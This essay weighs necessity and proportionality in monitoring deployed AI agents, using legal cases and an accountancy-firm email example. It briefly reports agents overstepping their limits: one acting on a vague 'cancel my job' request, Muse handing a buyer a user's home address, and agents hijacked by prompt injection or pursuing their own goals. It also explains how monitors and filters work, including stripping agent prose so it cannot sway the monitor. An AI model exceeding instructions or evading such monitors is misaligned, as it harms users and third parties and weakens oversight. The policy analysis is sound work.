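# Necessity and proportionality in monitoring deployed AI agents

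## What is monitored when an AI agent is at work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code shell. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent runs in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action, often while the user is busy elsewhere. Agents used to be mostly for programmers, but Meta launched one for the general public, Muse, in September 2026, and OpenAI sells a line of always-on assistants called "dots". *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting (editing files, running code, moving money) rather than looking things up rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

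The companies that build and run AI agents check their actions, sometimes read the model's reasoning, keep logs, and in some cases let staff read what users wrote. How much of this they should do is unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that drew on 87 papers and three workshops, lists who should monitor, what, when and why as open questions. It also lists the risk of infringing privacy among the barriers to monitoring. For conflicts of this kind, lawyers have a necessity test, which is whether a less intrusive measure would do the job equally well. Applying it requires some knowledge of what can be monitored.

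### One task, step by step

Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff an AI agent that can read mail, check calendars and send messages. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The developer is the company that built the model and serves it over the internet. Nadia, an employee, types a request for the agent to answer Tom, a client, and offer him a time next week. Tom has never heard of the agent. He is a third party, someone whose data the agent handles although he never chose to use it.

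Nadia's request is the instruction. The model receives it together with the firm's standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, the model notes that it needs Tom's last message. It then makes a tool call to search the mailbox for Tom's name. The search returns more than the task needs: the latest message, in which Tom says he can't do Thursday because he has a hospital appointment, and an older thread about his brother's debts. A second call fetches next week's calendar, which includes the names of other clients and a meeting about a colleague's sick leave. The model reasons again, and this time it mentions the hospital in its chain of thought because that is why Thursday won't work. A third call sends Tom a reply offering Tuesday at three. Finally, the model produces its output, a line telling Nadia that the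 message has been sent.

The full record of all this is the trajectory. Most of it is content, which is what a person or the model wrote or read. Each step also produces metadata, which records when the step happened, on whose account and with which tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft open standard for how software should record its calls to an AI model, shows that engineers can separate the two cleanly. The type of operation and the provider's name are required. A conversation identifier is included if there is one, and the standard recommends recording token counts (a measure of text length) and the reason the model stopped. Recording the messages themselves is opt-in, with a warning that they probably contain sensitive personal information. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*,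 extends the scheme to agents, with separate operation types for starting an agent, retrieving data and running a tool. A firm that kept to the defaults would know that Nadia's assistant ran at 10:14 and how many tokens it used, but that log would hold no copy of Tom's message. These conventions apply to the customer's side of the connection and do not bind the developer at the other end.

It is fairly easy to say who wrote each item of these data or whom it describes, though legal ownership is a separate matter.

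| Data | In the example | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nadia's request | The user's, though it names Tom |
| Standing instructions, tool list | The firm's rules for its assistant | The deployer's |
| Retrieved messages | Tom's mail about the hospital and the debts | Third parties' (Tom and his brother), and the firm's as business correspondence |
| Calendar entries | Client names, the sick-leave meeting | The user's, the deployer's and other third parties' |
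| Chain of thought | The model's notes on why Thursday is out | Written by the model, about Nadia and Tom |
| Tool calls | Search terms, text of the reply | The user's, with details about Tom |
| Output | The line saying the reply has gone | The user's |
| Metadata | Times, conversation identifier, tool used | Mostly the user's and the deployer's |

The chain of thought is the awkward row because it can contain anyone's information, even though no person typed it. A firm that deleted Tom's mail from its records but kept the reasoning would still have the hospital appointment on file. Tom has little say in this. The security researcher Veronica Rivera told Grantham-Philips (2026), for *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, that when an agent reads your inbox, "it's also reading what your friends and family sent you".

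### Why anyone watches

Some monitoring involves little content. Checking that the servers can handle demand, which Rao and colleagues count as one of six categories of monitoring, requires little more than metadata. Monitoring is harder to justify for four other purposes, which involve more content: catching misuse by people, catching an agent that exceeds its instructions, investigating incidents, and learning how agents are used.

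The first thing overseers monitor for is misuse, such as a user having an agent write a thousand fraudulent invoices. Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argues that agents raise the risk of misuse because they can do more than simpler tools and depend less on the user's skill. Here the user is the suspect, and the overseer wants to see what the user asked for and what the agent did. A single action often leaves the user's intent unclear. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied nearly a million tool calls by its customers. It found agents building backdoors to steal access keys and disguising them as ordinary software features, but it expects that many of the riskiest cases were security tests. Other misuse is visible only when someone compares many requests, and the dispute over keeping content starts with these cases.

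An agent can also do harm that its user never wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety checks on the company's coding agent, gives four causes. The agent may be overeager and go past what the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect. Hostile text that it reads may hijack it, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own. The company's examples are mostly of the first two kinds. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Mailboxes are especially open to hijacking because anyone can send mail to them. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's files by email without the user clicking on anything.

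It can be hard to tell whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. Grantham-Philips describes how Matt Robb let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer turned up late at night. Robb had assumed that Muse would still ask first, but he had clicked "always allow" when he connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. A monitor that checked only permissions would therefore have found nothing wrong.

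When something goes wrong, somebody has to work out how it happened. In March 2026, for example, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Chan argues for activity logs because people may recognise a harm only long after it occurred; records of reasoning can help explain why an agent failed, and records of tool use can show whom the failure affected. If Tom complains that the reply named another client, the firm will want to find the calendar entry that the name came from. Nobody knows in advance which trajectory will matter, so the need to investigate failures favours keeping records of a great many harmless ones.

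The remaining purpose is closer to research. For its study of tool calls, Anthropic had a model score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, grouped similar calls together, and dropped any group with too few customers. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and nearly half were for software engineering. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. (The study gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so the last step of Nadia's errand falls in that 0.8%.) Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked the model's judgements against internal data and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This loss of accuracy seems tolerable for a question about averages.

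### Who watches, and when

The developer usually has the widest view of an agent's work. A company that runs an agent for its users tends to have access to all the agent's inputs and outputs, Chan notes, even if it chooses not to look. But when customers build their own agents on top of Claude, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one session, so it sees a mailbox search and a sent message without knowing that they belong to the same task. Anthropic can follow the work from start to finish in its own coding product.

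The deployer has context that the developer lacks. Nadia's firm knows who she is, who Tom is, and whether she was supposed to be writing to him. A cloud provider may stand between the two, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their own platforms. Cloud companies also rent computers to people who run agents themselves, with no developer involved. Chan suggests that in those cases the provider could at least look into unusually large uses of computing power. The evidence is therefore split among several companies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the information gaps between these companies, and that legal duties to disclose do not adequately fix the resulting "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is shared so widely that it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Pooling the records would help, but the combined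 file would reveal far more about Nadia and Tom than any of its parts.

When a check happens matters as much as where it happens. A check before an action sits between the agent's decision and the tool. Traditionally the user did this job by clicking "approve", but users are bad at it. They accept 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one routine prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which probably made them careless. Still, their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts, which looks a lot like fatigue. Since August 2026 the automated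 check has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans.

During the task, a scanner in the same product also checks each tool's output before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if the text looks like a hijacking attempt. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the product involves the human again.

Monitoring also includes review after the agent has acted. Anthropic took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and again for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This kind of review requires keeping the session content, whereas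 a check before an action needs only the content available at that moment, which can then be deleted.

### From trajectory to flag

A monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that scores an agent's activity for signs of harm. It receives all or part of the trajectory, with written guidance on what counts as suspicious, and returns a judgement. Under one prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, the monitor gives a suspicion score between 0 (the actions fit the task) and 100 (probably malicious). Under another, which includes the reminder that "Human attention is limited", it extracts at least ten verbatim quotations as evidence. For Nadia's errand, that evidence could easily include Tom's line about the hospital.

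When a trajectory's score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a flag, a signal that the trajectory may need review. If the operator sets the threshold at 70, a trajectory that scores 72 goes to review and one that scores 68 passes. Lowering the threshold to 50 catches more harmful trajectories but also flags more innocent ones. Any threshold will miss some harmful trajectories or flag some innocent ones unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

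Anthropic's published figures show how reducing false alarms can let more dangerous actions through. Its coding monitor gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a numerical score, and it works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, checks every action that simpler rules have not already cleared. A slower check with written reasoning then re-examines only the actions the filter blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, or roughly 850. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40. But on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough number, because a single case moves the result by nearly two percentage points. The two-stage design also lowers computing costs. Anthropic used a similar arrangement to cut the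 computing overhead of a different set of safety filters from 23% to about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

The consequences of a flag vary. In Claude Code, the flag normally goes back to the agent, which tries a safer route, so a false alarm leads to one retry and no human review. Elsewhere, a flag sends the trajectory to a human reviewer, who may read an innocent user's mail whenever there is a false alarm. Researchers also study monitoring as part of control protocols, which are arrangements for using AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

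Monitors also differ in how much data they receive. The coding monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot use it to sway the monitor, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. Anthropic did this for accuracy, but a similar monitor at Nadia's firm would also give Tom some privacy, because it would check the reply without seeing his messages. The scanner for hijacking attempts would still have to read all his messages, because any attack would be in them, and an investigator might later want to see everything.

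## The least-invasive-means test and its competing versions

A necessity test forbids a firm to use a monitor that reads a person's mail if one that doesn't would catch just as much harm. European lawyers treat this test as one step in a longer proportionality test. The US Supreme Court has declined to require it for searches, even in a case where an employer read an employee's text messages. People also use the phrase "least invasive means" for two different rules, which can give different results on the same facts.

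### The steps and their order

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises EU lawmakers on privacy, and its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) sets out the steps in order. The guidance concerns laws, but the same reasoning works for a firm choosing a monitor.

A measure first needs a legitimate aim, a purpose that the law accepts as worth pursuing. The aim also has to be specific, and the EDPS wants enough detail for a reader to tell which uses of data it covers and whether they are necessary for it. "Safety" would be a poor aim for Nadia's firm because almost any record might serve it. "Stopping the agent from writing to people the user did not name" is much better because the firm can test whether tool calls alone are enough for that.

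The next requirement, suitability, is that the measure advances its aim. The EDPS notes that this test is very often not difficult to pass. A firm would fail it if it stored every trajectory to catch hijacked agents but never examined any. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets a slightly stricter test, in which the measure must reach a minimum level of effectiveness and the regulator must apply it consistently.

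A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. Mougán and colleagues describe this as a ban on using a sledgehammer to crack a nut.

A measure that passes the earlier tests must then pass a balancing test, also called proportionality in the strict sense, which requires that its burden not outweigh its benefit. Under the EDPS's approach, the assessor first gauges how serious the interference is, then asks whether the aim is important enough to justify it, taking account of any safeguards. Even the least invasive effective monitor can fail this test if what it protects is trivial.

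The order matters because a failure at any step ends the inquiry. If a lighter monitor would do the job equally well, the firm can't rescue the heavier one by pointing out how terrible the harm would be, since the lighter monitor prevents the same harm. (Some writers count three steps and some four. As *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains, the traditional scheme treats the legitimate aim as part of suitability.)

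The steps also require different kinds of evidence. According to *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, which follows the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, suitability and necessity concern what is factually possible, while balancing concerns the competing legal principles. Engineers can in principle measure how much two monitors catch, but not how much of Tom's privacy it is worth losing to catch a fraud.

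### Necessity in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Its data minimisation rule, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, but the rule doesn't define "necessary". The fullest recent explanation is in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023).

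The case began when Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook's terms of use. Meta collected data about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and in Meta's other services, linked the data to their accounts, and used it. The authority found that the users had not validly consented. Without valid consent, a company needs one of the GDPR's other legal grounds, each of which requires the processing to be necessary.

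Meta could argue that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The Court of Justice of the European Union read that ground narrowly. The processing must be objectively indispensable to the service, with "no workable, less intrusive alternatives". Personalised content is useful to Facebook's users, but the judges thought Meta could offer an equivalent social network without it. This ground would be little help to an AI developer processing Tom's data, because it covers only contracts with the person whose data the company processes, and Tom has no contract with the developer.

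A company can also rely on its own or someone else's legitimate interests, which is the more likely ground for monitoring an agent. The Court set three conditions, all required: the company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. To assess need, a national court has to check that the interest "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights, and it has to consider data minimisation at the same time. Suitability isn't a separate condition, but the need condition largely covers it because, as the EDPS notes, a measure that isn't reasonably effective can't be necessary.

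The words "just as effectively" make the test less strict than its name suggests. A company has to replace its monitor only if a less invasive one would work as well, and "reasonably" presumably excludes alternatives that exist only in theory.

The judgment is strict in other respects. The company must prove that it processes data lawfully, so a developer that wanted to read chains of thought would probably have to show that it had considered what a monitor could do without them. The Court also addressed health data and other sensitive data, which the GDPR bars companies from processing unless an exception applies. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings all of the data under the ban. This applies whether or not the company wanted the item, and whether it concerns a user or somebody else. The case involved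 a social network, but a mailbox search that returns Tom's hospital appointment along with everything else looks uncomfortably similar.

A company also cannot easily justify processing personal data as a way to protect the public. The German court had asked whether Meta could justify its processing as a way to combat harmful behaviour, promote security or do research for safety. The Court of Justice answered that the processing could not, in principle, count as necessary to protect someone's vital interests or to perform a public task, but left the German court to check the facts. A developer that monitors agents for safety would therefore probably have to rely on legitimate interests, which require a balancing test.

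A later case applied data minimisation to Meta's advertising. *The Data Brief*, a publication from the London barristers 5 Essex, reports that the same court held that a company may not collect personal data in a "generalised and indiscriminate manner". That rules out storing everything just because it might be useful later. It does not obviously rule out a monitor that scans everything for a defined purpose and then deletes the data, which is one reason to state the purpose precisely.

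### An employer reads an employee's messages

Nadia's position is closer to that of the employee in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. This court is separate from the EU's court and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. In 2007 a private company recorded everything Mr Bărbulescu wrote on Yahoo Messenger, confronted him with a 45-page transcript of conversations with his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect him, and listed six factors that national courts should consider when an employer monitors communications.

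| Factor | What happened in the Romanian case |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice in advance? | He knew of the ban on personal use, but apparently not that the company might read his messages |
| How far did the monitoring go, and how many people saw the results? | The company recorded all his messages in real time and printed them; the national courts did not examine this |
| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | One court mentioned damage to IT systems, legal liability and trade secrets, though he had exposed the company to none of these |
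| Could a less intrusive method have worked? | Neither court examined this sufficiently |
| What were the consequences, and did the employer use the results for its declared aim? | He lost his job, the most severe sanction; neither court considered how serious this was |
| Did the employee have adequate safeguards? | The courts never established when the company had first read the messages |

The judges distinguished between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content, which is more invasive and "requires weightier justification". An employer should therefore ask whether it could achieve its aim without reading the full contents. The company had shown Bărbulescu charts comparing his internet activity with his colleagues' before it produced the transcript. The charts were arguably enough to start a conversation about time-wasting.

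According to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, the ruling faulted the Romanian courts for failing to determine whether the employer could have used less intrusive measures. However, it did not find that such measures would have worked, and it leaves states wide discretion over how to regulate monitoring at work. It therefore supports a duty to consider alternatives and give reasons, which is weaker than a requirement to use the least intrusive method.

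The European Court of Human Rights called the employer's reasons "theoretical" because nothing suggested that this employee had posed any such risk. If that reasoning applied to all monitoring, much of the monitoring of AI agents would be hard to justify, since most checks look for harm that the user in question has given no sign of causing. I doubt the judges meant it to apply that broadly.

They were dealing with the constant recording of one man's messages, without notice, which led to his dismissal. A check that covers everyone, gives notice and keeps nothing is a different case. The six factors all concern the employee, though. They don't cover the brother and the fiancée, whose words were also in the transcript, and they wouldn't cover Tom.

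### Why the US Supreme Court refuses the test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It restrains the government, not private companies, so its case law is only an analogy for AI developers. But the Supreme Court's reasons for refusing to require the least intrusive means would apply to almost any kind of monitoring.

In *Vernonia School District 47J v. Acton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld random drug testing of school athletes in an Oregon district where athletes were at the centre of a drug problem. The district required every athlete to agree to urine tests and drew 10% of their names at random each week. James Acton's parents refused to sign, arguing that the school could instead test only pupils it suspected, which would be less intrusive. The Court weighed the intrusion against the district's interest and counted several limits in the programme's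 favour, including that the laboratory looked only for drugs and that only a few members of staff saw the results. It said it had "repeatedly refused" to hold that only the least intrusive practicable search is reasonable.

The majority also doubted that testing on suspicion was less intrusive. Parents who accepted random tests might not accept accusatory ones, which would carry a badge of shame. Teachers might pick on troublesome pupils who took no drugs, and they were not trained to spot drug use. Justice O'Connor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that blanket searches threaten liberty more because they can reach thousands or millions of people, whereas a person can avoid a search based on suspicion by not acting suspiciously. The same disagreement arises with AI agents, because an automated monitor that reads every trajectory avoids singling anyone out but subjects everyone to monitoring.

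The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ontario v. Quon* (2010) is closer still. A police department in Ontario, California, gave its officers pagers with a monthly limit of 25,000 characters. Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding the limit and paying the extra fees. His chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work, so the department got two months of message transcripts from the wireless company. Quon had sent or received 456 messages during working hours in August 2002, and at most 57 were about work. Some of his messages were sexually explicit. An internal investigator later removed the messages Quon had sent off duty, but his superiors had already reviewed the transcripts.

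An appeals court held the search of Quon's pager messages unreasonable because the chief had a "host of simple ways" to answer his question without it. He could have warned Quon that for one month the pager was for work only and that someone would read every message, or asked him to count the characters himself or black out the personal messages. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. The search had a legitimate purpose, covered only two months, and involved a pager that Quon knew the department might audit. The justices also repeated two reasons from older cases for not requiring the least intrusive search. Such a rule could raise "insuperable barriers" to nearly all searches, and judges looking back "can almost always imagine some alternative means". According to a commentary from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, the American question is instead whether the officials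 acted unreasonably in failing to see or pursue the less intrusive option.

Both reasons are better arguments against a loose version of the test than against the European one, which counts an alternative only if it would have worked just as well. Asking Quon to black out his own messages would not have worked as well, because he had good reason to hide the personal ones. The month of work-only use is harder to dismiss, since it would have shown how many characters police work required, although Quon might have changed his habits knowing that someone was reading. The worry about hindsight is also weaker when an organisation is designing a monitor, because it can compare the options before it collects anything.

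Three people who had exchanged messages with Quon also sued, including his estranged wife. They argued only that the search was unreasonable as to them because it was unreasonable as to him, so they lost when he did. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether someone who knowingly writes to an employer's device can expect privacy.

American law has a least-restrictive-means rule for speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that, under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that a law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. The law may therefore fail if the government cannot rule out a less restrictive alternative. By contrast, courts may uphold a search even when a less intrusive alternative exists.

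### The test in symbols

Let *m* stand for a monitoring regime, a complete arrangement that fixes what the monitor reads, who keeps the data and for how long. Let e(m) be its effectiveness and i(m) its intrusion. The strong version of the necessity test rejects *m* only if some available regime *m′* satisfies both of these conditions:

e(m′) ≥ e(m) and i(m′) < i(m)

This version of the test sets a strict requirement for the alternative, which must be fully as effective as the original regime. This is close to the wording in the Meta case. Economists call the underlying idea Pareto-optimality, where nobody can improve one thing without making another worse, and Alexy uses it to explain suitability in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014). If a measure harms one interest and does nothing for the other, dropping it helps the first without harming the second. Necessity extends this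 reasoning to pairs of measures, because replacing a more invasive regime with an equally effective, less invasive one does not reduce safety.

In the threshold version, we fix a required level of effectiveness, e*, and choose the regime with the smallest i(m) among those with e(m) ≥ e*. This is probably what most people mean by "the least invasive method that works".

Suppose that Nadia's firm has four options. The numbers are invented, and effectiveness is the share of harmful tasks that the regime detects.

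| Regime | What it involves | Detected | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A monitor reads the agent's actions only | 60% | 1 |
| B | A monitor reads actions and reasoning, then discards them | 85% | 2 |
| C | As B, plus 30 days of storage with the customer | 93% | 3 |
| D | As B, plus 30 days of storage at the developer, with staff review | 93% | 5 |

The strong version rules out only D, because C detects just as much with less intrusion. A is less intrusive than B but misses 25 more harmful tasks in every hundred, and B misses eight more than C. The test does not help the firm choose among these three remaining regimes, which range from a light check to a month of stored correspondence.

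With a threshold of 90%, A and B drop out and C wins over D on intrusion. The result depends heavily on where the threshold lies:

| Required detection | Regime chosen |
|---|---|
| Up to 60% | A |
| Above 60%, up to 85% | B |
| Above 85%, up to 93% | C |
| Above 93% | None |

Whoever sets e* therefore largely determines which monitoring regime is chosen. If no regime meets the threshold, the firm must find a better monitor, accept a lower threshold or keep the agent away from the task. Setting the threshold also means deciding how many missed cases are tolerable for the sake of privacy, which is an early balancing judgement. In law, this judgement can be made under suitability, where Mougán and colleagues include minimum effectiveness, but the law doesn't specify a number.

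The strong version has a different weakness. It would stop rejecting D if D detected 94% instead of 93%, however much more intrusive D was. Real measurements are seldom precise enough to show a one-point difference, and Anthropic's small test of its coding monitor on overeager behaviour was not. A sensible assessor would allow a margin of error and treat 93% and 94% as equal. The margin has to stay small, because with a margin of eight points B would count as equal to C, and the test would reject C as well.

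Without a threshold, choosing between A, B and C requires balancing. Under Alexy's rule, the greater the harm to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* sets out his formula for this rule. For each side, the assessor multiplies three numbers: how badly the decision would restrict that interest, how much the interest weighs in general, and how reliable the factual assumptions are. The assessor then divides one product by the other to see which side prevails.

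The step from B to C illustrates the method, assuming that safety and privacy have equal general weight, 1 each. Losing eight points of detection is a moderate harm to safety, scored 2, and the month of storage is a light harm to privacy, scored 1. The detection figures come from a small test, so their reliability is only ½, while the storage is not in doubt, so its reliability is 1. The total is 2 × 1 × ½ = 1 for safety and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for privacy, a tie. If a larger test raised the reliability of the detection figures to 1, safety would outweigh privacy by two to one. If instead the assessor regraded the storage as a moderate harm, privacy would outweigh safety by the same margin. The arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to locate, but the grades are still judgements.

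### What a single intrusion score hides

Unlike the formula, the strong version needs only the order of the intrusion scores. C beats D whether D scores 5 or 500. Claiming that the step from C to D is "twice as bad" as the step from B to C would require a unit of intrusion, which doesn't exist.

Even the ranking of measures by invasiveness is open to dispute. The EDPS lists several factors that make an interference serious, including how sensitive the data are, how many people can see them and whether the people affected know about it. A measure can be milder on one factor and more serious on another. A machine that scans a million mailboxes and a person who reads ten of them intrude in different ways, and the justices in the Vernonia case disagreed about whether random or suspicion-based drug testing was worse.

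The scores also combine intrusions on people whose interests differ. C is scored as less intrusive than D because the data stay with the customer and no one at the developer reads them. But the customer is Nadia's employer. She may well prefer that a stranger at a distant company, rather than her manager, hold her drafts. In that case D is less intrusive than C for her, whatever it is for the firm, and the strong version, which had rejected only D, would no longer reject it on her account.

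Comparing each kind of intrusion separately for each person affected avoids the false precision. A regime then fails the test only if an alternative is at least as effective, no more intrusive for anyone in any respect, and less intrusive for someone in at least one. This version of the test rejects even fewer regimes and leaves more to balancing. The effectiveness figure also hides differences, since C and D may each catch 93% of harmful tasks without catching the same ones.

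### Three ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Data minimisation overlaps with necessity, and the Court of Justice of the European Union examines the two together. But minimisation is a rule about personal data, while a necessity test compares whole monitoring regimes. C and D might store the same text for the same 30 days, but they differ in who holds it and who may read it. Counting the data collected would miss that difference. Minimisation also requires data to be adequate for their purpose, so a log with too little detail to show what the agent did could fail the rule while still exposing Nadia's working hours.

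Least privilege is a security principle that limits what the agent itself can access. If the firm let Nadia's agent open only the latest message from a named client, the thread about Tom's brother's debts would never enter the trajectory, and no monitor could read it. These limits reduce both the harm an agent can do and what monitoring reveals, so they belong among the alternatives in any necessity test. They don't replace monitoring, because an agent can still misuse the access it needs, for example by sending the wrong mail when it has permission to send mail.

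People who work on AI policy often use "proportionality" to mean that riskier systems should get more scrutiny. Mougán and colleagues address the related question of how much testing a regulator may demand from the makers of the most advanced models, and they consider the burden on those companies. A monitoring rule could be cheap for a developer and still burden Tom heavily, so a regulator that counted only compliance costs would overlook its effect on him.

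More risk can justify more monitoring, but only by changing the threshold or the balancing. If Nadia's agent could also pay invoices, each missed case might cost far more, and the firm would have a better argument for C over B, but not for D, which would still catch no more than C.

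## What makes monitoring intrusive, and to whom

How intrusive a monitor is depends on what it collects, whether a machine or a person reads it, how long it is kept, whether it identifies a person, who holds it, and what else they may do with it. Changing one of these at a time shows how much each matters. As a starting case, suppose the developer runs an automated monitor on Nadia's errand. The monitor reads the whole trajectory, including Tom's hospital appointment and his brother's debts, scores it, and deletes the text within seconds. The score carries no account name, and the developer uses it only to stop hijacked agents.

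### Changing one thing at a time

Restricting the monitor to metadata would help Tom a great deal, since the developer would learn nothing about a hospital. But metadata can still be revealing. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute on automated analysis by police and intelligence agencies, notes that some people present metadata as the privacy-friendly option, while others argue that what analysts can infer from it may be just as intrusive as the content. If Nadia's agent wrote to a divorce lawyer twice a week, the address alone would show that she was consulting one.

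Content and metadata can also be hard to separate. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who uses a writing assistant to polish an email asking for a raise. The user deletes a sentence about treatment costs, pauses for 42 seconds over the salary, and rewrites the opening three times. The paper classes these editing traces as metadata, yet they reveal what the user decided to leave out.

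If the monitor were an employee of the developer reading the same text, a stranger would know that Tom is going to hospital. The text would still be deleted within seconds, but deleting it wouldn't make the employee forget.

If a developer keeps the text for 30 days, then at any point in that month a hacker could steal it, a court could order the developer to hand it over, or an employee could read it out of curiosity. Some products keep text even when the user has asked for privacy. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues reviewed the published settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies and found that Perplexity's incognito threads are kept for 24 hours, Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Claude's incognito chats for 30 days.

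Attaching a name to the record makes it possible to act against someone. Chan distinguishes aggregated information (such as the number of agents that sent mail today), records without the user's identity, and records with it. Removing Nadia's name does little for Tom, however, because his name is in the text. Linking errands together can also expose things that no single errand would. Kochar and colleagues built a test system in which eight ordinary web searches, on subjects such as metformin side effects and food benefits, contained no direct personal data. Software still used them to compile a profile of the user's health, money, housing, mental health and job status.

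Moving the stored copy from the developer to Nadia's firm affects Nadia and Tom differently. Tom wrote to the firm, so it already has his message and a second copy there adds little, while a copy at the developer puts his message with a company he has never dealt with. Nadia may prefer that the developer hold the copy rather than her own manager. Chan worries more broadly about developers and other companies that run agents for many people. If agents take over much of what people do, records about agents become records about their users, and a company or a government could abuse those records for surveillance. One possible remedy is a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

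Finally, the developer could use the text for something other than catching hijacked agents, such as training a model or choosing adverts. Nadia might object to this more than to the monitoring, but she may not be able to refuse. Only 14 of 29 products in the audit by Kochar and colleagues documented a way to opt out of sale or sharing for advertising, and only 7 of 29 documented a way to opt out of analytics or product improvement. Users can also allow a new use by accident. If someone has turned off Gemini's activity history but sends Google feedback, they also send the last 24 hours of their chats, which Google may use to improve the product.

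These effects don't simply add up, because several of them depend on the developer keeping the text. If the developer deletes it at once, nobody can read it next week, link it to earlier errands or train a model on it. Deleting the text doesn't remove the flag, though, and a note that Nadia's account "may be involved in fraud" could do her more harm than a copy of her mail.

### Two attempts to grade intrusion

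Chan compares three kinds of measure that would make agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Each comes in versions that differ in how much they reveal and how much they intrude, and the more informative versions are usually more intrusive. Chan doesn't rank identifiers as the mildest kind and logs as the most intrusive.

An identifier could be a note in the reply to Tom that an AI agent wrote it. The developer would learn nothing new about anyone from this note, and it is the only one of the three measures from which Tom would learn anything. A fuller identifier would include an agent card (Chan's term), which might contain the user's identity and the goal they gave the agent. Showing such a card to every service Nadia's agent contacted would probably expose her more than keeping a private log of times and tool names.

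Chan compares real-time monitoring to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages on arrival, which is different from keeping everyone's chats. A real-time monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on sending passwords. Activity logs range from brief summaries to a record of everything the agent did. An investigator might have access to all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only particular ones after giving a compelling reason.

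Janjeva and colleagues interviewed 14 people, mostly from British government agencies and law enforcement, and drew up a long list of questions under six headings. They wrote the questions for agencies with legal powers to intrude, but most also apply to companies.

| Factor | A question from the framework, shortened | At Nadia's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Could the volume of data be smaller? | The agent could fetch only Tom's latest message and leave the debts alone |
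| Results | Who will have access to the results? | A flag might go to Nadia's manager |
| Human inspection | Does a person look only after automated filtering? | Perhaps only after a flag, perhaps never |
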